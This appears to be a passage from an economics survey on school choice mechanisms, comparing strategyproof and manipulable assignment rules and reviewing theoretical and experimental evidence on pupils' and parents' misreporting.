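The largest differences come from Budapest. *The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice* (2022) compares mechanisms using the preferences of 10,131 pupils over 244 schools. One of these, a manipulable *rank-minimizing* mechanism, assigns pupils to schools that are as high on their lists, on average, as possible. It places the average pupil 16% of the way down her list, compared with 29% under top trading cycles and 35% under deferred acceptance. These positions change little in simulations where some pupils misreport. Mennle and Seuken (2014) likewise found that pupils in Mexico City get higher-ranked schools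 under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance, assuming they report honestly.

These two studies measure what organisers might gain by giving up strategyproofness, not the value of intensities, because the rank-minimizing mechanism uses only rankings. Averaging positions also makes an assumption about intensities, that a fall from first to second choice is as bad as a fall from ninth to tenth.

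### What admissions data cannot show

Simulations like the one for Seattle run each mechanism on the estimated utilities as if pupils had reported them honestly. They can therefore show how good the assignments would be under honest reports, but not whether pupils would have reason to be honest. Establishing that a mechanism is strategyproof requires a proof, although a single profitable lie found in the data is enough to refute it.

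Eraslan and colleagues therefore prove separate theorems about large markets, and the proof assistant Lean checked all 44 parts of the paper's theorems. They prove that the envy-free mechanism is strategyproof in the large if it maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of pupils' expected utilities, whether the possible utilities form a finite set, a continuum or a mixture of the two. This guarantee can fail if the mechanism maximises total utility instead. One likely reason is that the best assignment then solves a linear program, whose solution can jump when a single report changes slightly. An organiser who wants the guarantee may therefore have to accept a smaller average gain.

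The welfare-maximising pseudomarket lacks this guarantee under either objective. With a strictly concave objective, a pupil may gain from lying, on average over the others' reports, no matter how the mechanism breaks ties. With total utility as the objective, she may gain from lying at particular profiles of reports, even if the best assignment is unique both when she is honest and when she lies. One could not have detected these failures from the estimate of 0.002.

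Some organisers raise applicants' priority at the schools they rank higher, as a rough substitute for collecting intensities. In Taiwan, for example, applicants lose exam points at schools they place lower on their lists. Eguchi (2026), in *The Limits of Rank-Dependent Priorities in School Choice*, proves that if a mechanism of this kind is strategyproof and always produces a stable matching for the adjusted priorities, its outcome is always the same as that of deferred acceptance with the original priorities. In such stable mechanisms, the adjustment therefore either has no effect on the outcome or makes the mechanism manipulable.

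*Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (Echenique and Pereyra, 2026) shows that such bonuses can still be compatible with honest reporting when schools break ties with separate lotteries. Suppose half the pupils prefer school a to b and half prefer b to a, and each school admits applicants whose lottery number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.5. Under deferred acceptance, a pupil has a 50% chance of getting her first choice, 25% of getting her second and 25% of getting neither. Now suppose each school admits pupils who rank it first if their number is below 0.6, and pupils who rank it second if their number is below 0.375. The chances become 60%, 15% and 25%, and each school still admits the same number of pupils. A pupil who reversed her list would only swap the 60% and 15% chances, so she does best by reporting honestly.

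This is consistent with Eguchi's theorem, which requires honesty to be best even when pupils know their priorities. Echenique and Pereyra require it to be best only before the draw, when the pupil chooses her list without knowing her lottery numbers. If she knew that her numbers were 0.7 at a and 0.5 at b, she would gain by listing b first even if she preferred a.

People may misreport their preferences even when a mechanism is strategyproof. Budish and Kessler cite an experiment by Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) in which 23% of participants misreported to a strategyproof mechanism, although the researchers had told them their preferences over the five options. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) compared deferred acceptance with two manipulable mechanisms, including the rank-minimizing one. Parents frequently manipulated all three, and the rates of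 truth-telling did not differ significantly. Using admissions data from Paris, *Beyond Truth-Telling* (Fack, Grenet and He, 2015) rejects the hypothesis that pupils list schools truthfully, but does not reject the hypothesis that the resulting matching is stable.

Some of these lies may be harmless, such as leaving out a school that would never have admitted the pupil, but others may lose her a place she wanted. An organiser who adopts a strategyproof mechanism can promise families that honesty will not hurt them, but still has to convince them.
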